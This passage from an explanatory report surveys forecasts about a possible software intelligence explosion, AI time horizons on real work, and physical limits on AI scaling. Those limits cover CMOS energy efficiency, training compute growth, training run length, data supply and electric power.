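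Patel and Han describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding them together explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the effects overlap a good deal. The joint gain was about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold. The joint yearly gain of 1.57-fold is also well below Ho's threefold rate for pre-training. Patel and Han give several reasons for the lower rate, including that their runs were too small to show scale-dependent gains and that they didn't test synthetic data or data from human experts.

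Their result supports Millidge for small models. It may not hold for large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a paper in which filtering helped small training runs but became harmful with enough compute. So the share of progress due to data could shrink with scale while the transformer's share grows, and neither experiment was large enough to test this.

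Ho thinks both explanations are partly right, though he isn't sure the numbers add up. He gives data more credit for the year before his essay, when models improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependence.

### Whether AI research could speed itself up

These causes matter for forecasts of what happens once AI can do AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, the better software provides more or smarter AI researchers, and progress accelerates without more hardware.

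Daniel Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition for this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and progress accelerates until, in the example, it becomes infinite after eight months.

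The "returns to software R&D", usually written r, determine which case applies. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. The threshold is an r of 1, and r is about 0.63 in the first example and about 1.7 in the second.

In November 2025, Epoch AI published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Parker Whitfill try to estimate r and explain why the result deserves little confidence. Their first method uses the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all above 1, with very wide uncertainty.

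Their second method uses OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. It divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, with a weight of about two-thirds on compute and one-third on staff. In continuously compounded yearly rates, that gives

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The 1.1 is the familiar threefold yearly gain. The other two rates are for OpenAI's spending on compute and its number of employees.

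But in a software intelligence explosion, compute stays fixed and only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill say that, under a standard economic assumption about how the two combine, this means dividing r by about three, which brings all their estimates below 1.

The data have other problems. Data on language papers leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which came from computer vision. OpenAI's figures leave out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r could be higher. For output, there is only an average rate of software progress and no reliable year-by-year record.

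The model came from economics, where research inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill doubt that it works when the number of researchers grows by orders of magnitude. It puts no limit on how many can usefully work at once, and most versions count extra AI workers without allowing for smarter ones. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell addressed the first gap, arguing that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining research could delay an explosion even with millions of automated researchers.

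Ho and Whitfill wanted experiments that separate the effects of data from those of algorithms, which is roughly what Patel and Han did ten months later. They also suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much a shortage holds them back, and testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Testing this at the frontier is expensive because it takes enough compute for a frontier training run.

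### Ho's 15% and Davidson's reply

By February 2026, Ho had two reasons to revise the estimates of r, one raising them and the other lowering them. The first was his new guess that software progress was about tenfold a year, where earlier estimates had assumed threefold. More progress from the same research means higher returns, so Ho expected the correction to raise r several-fold. In the OpenAI calculation, it roughly doubles r, from 0.96 to 2.0. Dividing that by three to account for fixed compute still leaves only about 0.67.

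The second reason was scale-dependence. If much of the measured progress came from running a few inventions at ever larger scale, the models wrongly attribute gains from bigger training runs to researchers. Some earlier models had accounted for a separate problem, the shortage of compute for experiments, but Ho knew of none that counted larger training runs as a source of software progress.

Ho sees possible ways around the bottleneck. Automated researchers might find methods that scale unusually well, or many small improvements that work at any scale. He suspects this is hard, because otherwise people would have found them already. Better data may be an easier route. Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could improve datasets by trial and error.

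Ho concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than he had thought before looking into it, but that the bottlenecks weren't strong enough to rule it out. In a note, he put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at "something like" 15%, assuming that AI research has been automated. At his estimate of the current rate, that much progress would take five years.

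Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about the returns. They cite Epoch's central estimates of r for several fields, including 1.4 for computer vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 0.8 for computer chess. Ho helped develop the statistical method behind Epoch's estimates, so the two sides disagree less about the data than about what the data leave out. Eth and Davidson also point out that progress could be fast even if it eventually fizzles out. If software efficiency initially doubles in a month and r is 0.7, it still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

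Davidson answers the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection borrows a formula from economics in which labour and capital are poor substitutes for each other. With compute fixed, even unlimited AI labour can then speed up progress only to a maximum of

2^(−1/ρ)

times the present rate, where ρ is a negative number that measures how well one input can replace the other. An estimate from American manufacturing gives a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum of about six times the present rate. A ρ of −0.2 gives 32 times.

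Davidson thinks a maximum below ten is implausible for AI research. The economic studies cover situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but an explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. As algorithms improve, the same hardware can also run more experiments. His best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would make compute a serious limit only late in an explosion.

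Davidson argues that algorithmic progress doesn't depend only on experiments close in size to the largest models. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. Gundlach's results weaken this argument. Training runs grew enormously in that decade, and if much of the improvement came from that growth, we can't tell from the past decade how algorithms would progress once the growth stopped.

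Scale-dependence can also support Davidson's side. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may open up a new set of useful methods, many of them still unexplored when AI takes over the research. Past progress at fixed compute would then be a poor guide to future progress. This is possible, but no one has measured how many such methods remain. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data, predicting that bottlenecks will slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

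Ho leans against expecting an explosion and Davidson calls one plausible, but their numerical estimates differ little. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, and Ho's 15% is inside that range. Their probabilities would support much the same precautions.

### Time horizons and real work

All of this assumes that AI can do the research. On 9 October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by David Owen and Lynette Bye, who answer in the subtitle that AI can't yet but "will claim otherwise". Six weeks later, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

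The two findings are compatible, because a research job involves more than tasks with checkable answers. Neither settles the value of r, which determines whether the feedback loop would accelerate, because both concern how close AI is to starting the loop. In a June 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Joe Kwon had proposed a way to track the automation of AI research more closely.

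When the best models could only do tasks about an hour long, Ho warned against reading too much into METR's measurements. In his 2025 Epoch AI essay *Where is my ten minute AGI*, he asks why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks.

Part of his answer is that METR's tasks mostly involve software, and other kinds of work can give very different results. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, people scored about 73% on tasks that typically took them under two minutes, while the best AI system scored 42.5%. The result also depends on how reliable the AI must be. METR's one-hour figure was for a 50% success rate, and it fell to about 15 minutes at 80%. Ho extended the same curve to 99% and got less than a minute, though METR had cautioned that there was too little data for such high rates.

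Ho attributed the rest to context. When someone writes to ask for feedback or follow up on a conversation, a good reply depends on what was said before and what the recipient wants. He expected the need for such context to hold back automation in much of the economy.

In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Ho applied the question to his own work. He chose three tasks and gave a date for each.

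| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for a complex economic model | It worked, but many predictions were wrong | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Ho would rather have started again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The agent copied the main text to one site but made up the footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

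The third task takes Ho about two hours and is mostly copying and pasting. He was more pessimistic about the article than about the website, although he finds writing easier. Developers can test code automatically and have more to gain from selling it, so he expected them to improve AI's coding faster than its writing.

Ho didn't expect to lose his job once AI could do all three tasks. Even when AI can prepare good questions for a podcast, for instance, somebody still has to ask follow-ups during the recording. He thought people who forecast automation by listing the tasks in a job would tend to predict it too early.

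The same essay predicted that AI would handle software tasks of roughly one day by the end of 2026. In November, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, which is longer than a day even if a day means 24 hours of human work. Ho's doubts about other kinds of work have also held up so far. On 17 November, Epoch AI published Kelly Hong's test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from the institute, and none of them met its standard for an employee. This result fits the low odds Ho gave for 2026 and his 2025 complaint that long time horizons are little evidence of whether AI can do a whole job. It doesn't settle his three forecasts, since a model could fall short of the overall standard and still manage one of his tasks.

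## Calculated limits on energy, data and training time

Most AI forecasts assume that developers will keep getting more computing power, even if better software can replace some of it. Ho has co-written several analyses that try to estimate how long this growth can last. One concerns a physical limit on chips and gives no date for reaching it. The others cover the growth of training compute, the length of training runs, and the supply of text and electricity.

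### The least energy an operation can take

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum number of operations a CMOS processor could ever perform per joule of energy. CMOS is the transistor technology used in almost all current processors. Ho and his coauthors hoped to get within a factor of ten of the right answer.

The calculation starts from Landauer's principle, a result in physics. Erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

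k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (The paper gives 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2. The difference is trivial next to the other uncertainties.) A real transistor needs ten to a hundred times more, because it has to hold its state reliably. Ordinary chips then lose nearly all of that energy as heat each time the transistor switches.

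Chips also spend energy on the wires between transistors, which they have to charge and discharge to send a signal. Earlier work on the limits had mostly ignored these wires. The full model is

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

where E is the energy for one operation, the first term is the cost of switching transistors and the second is the cost of the wires.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
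| Q_S | Heat from one transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| N_T | Transistor switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C_L | Capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge it holds per volt) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L | Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| N | Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The ranges are for operations on 4-bit numbers, which take less energy than the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. One design for a 4-bit multiplier needs 368 transistors. Ho and his co-authors round this down to 300 and assume that a tenth of them switch at a time, which gives the lower figure of 30. For the upper figure they allow ten times as many transistors, to cover control logic and other overheads, and assume that nearly all of them switch. Each switch charges at least one wire, so N has the same range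 as N_T.

L is taken to be five times the spacing between transistors, which ranges from the smallest that looks physically possible to what an industry roadmap expects in 2037. Capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022, so allowing for a tenfold improvement is generous. Theory permits operation at 0.036 volts, but the authors doubted that complex circuits could work at that level and used 0.1 volts as their minimum.

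The model leaves out leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they aren't switching. The 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, have a fin-shaped design that spread in the 2010s, and they leak only about a hundredth of a watt in total. With an older design, they would leak about 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt rating. Near the efficiency limit, a chip as fast as the H100 would use about a hundredth of a watt for switching and wires, but its lower voltage would also reduce leakage to a thousandth of a watt or less. Leakage would be comparable to the power used by switching and wires only if that power fell to the most optimistic estimates.

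The team combined the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing a random value for each quantity and calculating E. Each draw was uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value of N_T between 30 and 300 was as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. They also varied the correlations between the quantities, since nobody knows how strongly they depend on one another, and this widened the spread of E.

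The result is a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. Setting every quantity to the middle of its range would give about 9 × 10¹⁵, with transistors and wires using roughly the same amount of energy. The simulated figure is lower because a high sampled energy use for either one greatly reduces efficiency, and a low value for the other can't offset it.

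These limits depend on the ranges used, and several of the endpoints are judgement calls. The calculation counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Real chips also fetch numbers from memory over much longer wires, so a practical ceiling could be considerably lower.

### How much room is left

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. To compare this with the ceiling, Ho and colleagues assume that the energy for an operation rises with the square of the number of bits, as the work does in schoolbook multiplication. A 16-bit operation then costs 16 times as much as a 4-bit one:

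4.7 × 10¹⁵ / 16 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁴

2.9 × 10¹⁴ / (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 207

Ho and colleagues take this to mean a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving before it rises another 207-fold. In a summary for Epoch AI, they estimate that it can still improve 50- to 1,000-fold.

The paper gives no date for reaching this limit, but it cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors. At that rate, a 207-fold gain, or 7.7 doublings, would take about 21 years, which puts the limit around 2044 if counted from the end of 2023. This date comes from simple arithmetic, not from a forecast by Ho. Changing the ceiling by one standard deviation moves the date by about six years in either direction, and progress would probably slow down before reaching the limit.

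Efficiency may have improved faster than that since. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year, doubling about every two years. Three years at that rate would improve efficiency by a factor of 2.7, leaving a factor of about 75 before the limit. This extrapolates from an average, and it may overstate progress towards the limit because developers have been moving to lower-precision numbers. A chip that does more operations per joule by using fewer bits per number is no closer to the limit for 16-bit operations.

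The division by 16 is also doubtful. The energy used by a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, but the energy needed to move a number grows only in proportion to its bits. The paper's survey of current chips lists about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and 600 for sending a single bit across the chip. If moving data dominates, a 16-bit operation uses closer to four times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The remaining room for improvement would then be about 840-fold, which adds two doublings, or about five years.

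The summary for Epoch AI also estimates how large a training run could get before its energy use became intolerable. At 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, a year-long run that used as much energy as the whole world consumed in 2021, about 5 × 10²⁰ joules, could perform roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. That is about ten billion times the training compute of GPT-4. A run using 1% of that energy could perform 10³³ FLOP. These upper limits assume chips that nobody has built yet, and cost or the difficulty of running such a cluster could stop developers much earlier.

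Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the hardware became free, the total cost would fall only elevenfold. A 207-fold gain in energy efficiency would bring the total reduction to about 2,300-fold, or somewhat under 40,000-fold if developers also switched from 16-bit to 4-bit operations. Cotra's biological anchors forecast allowed for a millionfold fall in the price of computation before it levelled off. If the CMOS estimate is about right, that is too optimistic unless electricity becomes much cheaper or a fundamentally different kind of chip is developed.

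Computing could move to a different kind of technology, but the paper excludes this by definition. The main exclusion is reversible or "adiabatic" computing, which recovers the energy stored in transistors and wires instead of turning it into heat. Ho and his co-authors also leave out analogue chips, optical connections, devices that compute with electron spin, memory that does its own calculations, and engineered materials such as carbon nanotubes. The 207-fold figure is therefore a limit on one technology, and is little help in predicting whether another will replace it.

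### Growth in training compute

The projections with dates mostly depend on how fast training compute grows. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), with Ho as the third of six authors, measured this growth by estimating the training compute of 123 milestone systems and fitting straight lines to its logarithm over time. Compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and every 5.7 months from 2010. The paper also identified a separate group of very large models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, whose training compute was about a hundred times that of other models but doubled only every 9.9 months.

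The team was unsure about that last trend and warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise. The trend relied on 16 models, which they had picked by intuition and justified afterwards with a statistical threshold. Later data suggest the slowdown was noise, at least for language models. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used for frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, or grown fivefold a year. A 9.9-month doubling time would have meant growth of only 2.3-fold a year.

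Training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that growth rate, the largest run would reach 10³⁵ FLOP in about 12 years. Chips improving at their historical pace would still be well short of the CMOS efficiency limit by then, so the run would need more energy than the world now uses in a year.

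Chip production is a nearer obstacle. Leading laboratories have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI points out that once their share is large, their growth will depend more on total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of frontier training compute.

### How long a training run should last

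A developer can also get more compute by training for longer. But hardware and methods keep improving, so a rival who starts later may finish on the same day with a better model. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) expresses this trade-off as a formula. Ho was one of its four authors.

Suppose that a developer has a fixed deadline and that the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. Waiting a little longer improves the hardware but shortens the run. The total computation is greatest when the run lasts

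1/g

years. Price-performance was then growing at a rate of about 0.281, which gives 3.6 years. If software also improves, its rate goes into g as well, and the best run is shorter. Growing budgets have the same effect, because waiting also brings more money.

| What improves while the developer waits | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 1.2 years |
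| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | 6.5 months |
| The same, but the developer can add new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

The headline figure of 14 to 15 months comes from the second row. The fourth row originally gave 2.5 months, which the authors corrected in 2023. They added the last row in May 2026.

The software rate came from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, and the authors called it their biggest uncertainty. In *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027* (2025), Emberson and Edelman replaced that rate with a threefold yearly gain, in line with Ho's 2024 paper on language models. Using this and newer hardware data, Epoch AI puts the limit at 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, so they would reach the limit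 around May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029).

That interval may be too narrow, because researchers disagree so much about the rate of software progress. If Ho's 2026 guess of tenfold yearly progress is right, and applies in full to the method a developer fixes at the start, the best run lasts only about four and a half months. Whitfill's largest correction implies progress of 12% a year, which would give almost two and a half years. The formula also assumes that developers want the most compute by a particular date. The 2022 paper argues that laboratories start runs at many different times, so whichever happens to choose a length near the best one will be ahead. This defence is reasonable when compute decides which model is best, but weaker when laboratories' methods differ a lot.

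### The supply of text

Larger models also need more text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the amount of public human writing with the amount developers train on. The figures here are from the 2024 revision.

They estimated the supply from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. Assuming about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), they estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of this is good enough to use, but developers can train on the same text several times. These two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective supply of around 400 trillion tokens.

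They averaged two projections of demand for data. One extended the historical growth in dataset size, about 2.4-fold a year, from the 10 trillion tokens typical of the largest datasets in 2024. The other was based on how much data the expected growth in compute would require. In the median projection, demand reaches supply in 2028, and the published range is 2026 to 2032. Training a model on all that text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, demand reaches supply about a year earlier.

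Grok 4's training compute was about a hundredth of that figure. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would reach it in a little under three years, around the middle of 2028, which agrees with the paper. This is only an indirect check, because compute spent on post-training doesn't use up web text in the same way and developers often keep the size of their datasets secret.

Villalobos and colleagues thought that running out of public text probably wouldn't stop progress. They were most hopeful about data generated by models, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. They also considered private messages and social media posts, which might raise the raw supply to three quadrillion tokens. Even if privacy law allowed their use, this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast.

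### Electric power

Many analysts expect electricity to run short before training text does. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing capacity. Anthropic has estimated that the US AI sector will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, while AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

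In December 2025 Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The essay appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose essays give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's.

SemiAnalysis, a chip and data centre research firm, estimates that an AI cloud earns $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of power for a year costs about $0.9 billion. A company could therefore pay double or triple the usual price for electricity and still gain much more than the extra cost if that got its data centre running sooner.

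Some companies already generate their own electricity. xAI put more than 500 megawatts of gas turbines near its data centres. In 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI was about to open a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Texas with no grid connection, powered by more than five hundred gas engines.

Much of the disagreement is about the grid. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the American grid operator PJM couldn't buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand. It argues that delivering power where people need it matters more than its source. A grid can be badly short of capacity while the richest AI companies get their power without it, so both sides may be right about different customers.

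Construction hasn't visibly stalled so far. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for power capacity at a single data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That supports Ho's side for the largest developers, but it doesn't show how much faster they would have built with easier access to power.

Demand for power could also rise faster if training runs stop getting longer. As of 2025, the power needed to train frontier models was doubling each year, while runs were getting 1.4 times as long and chips 1.4 times as efficient. Together, these trends imply that training compute grows about fourfold a year, close to the actual fivefold. If runs stopped getting longer, power would have to grow about 3.6-fold a year to sustain fivefold growth in compute.
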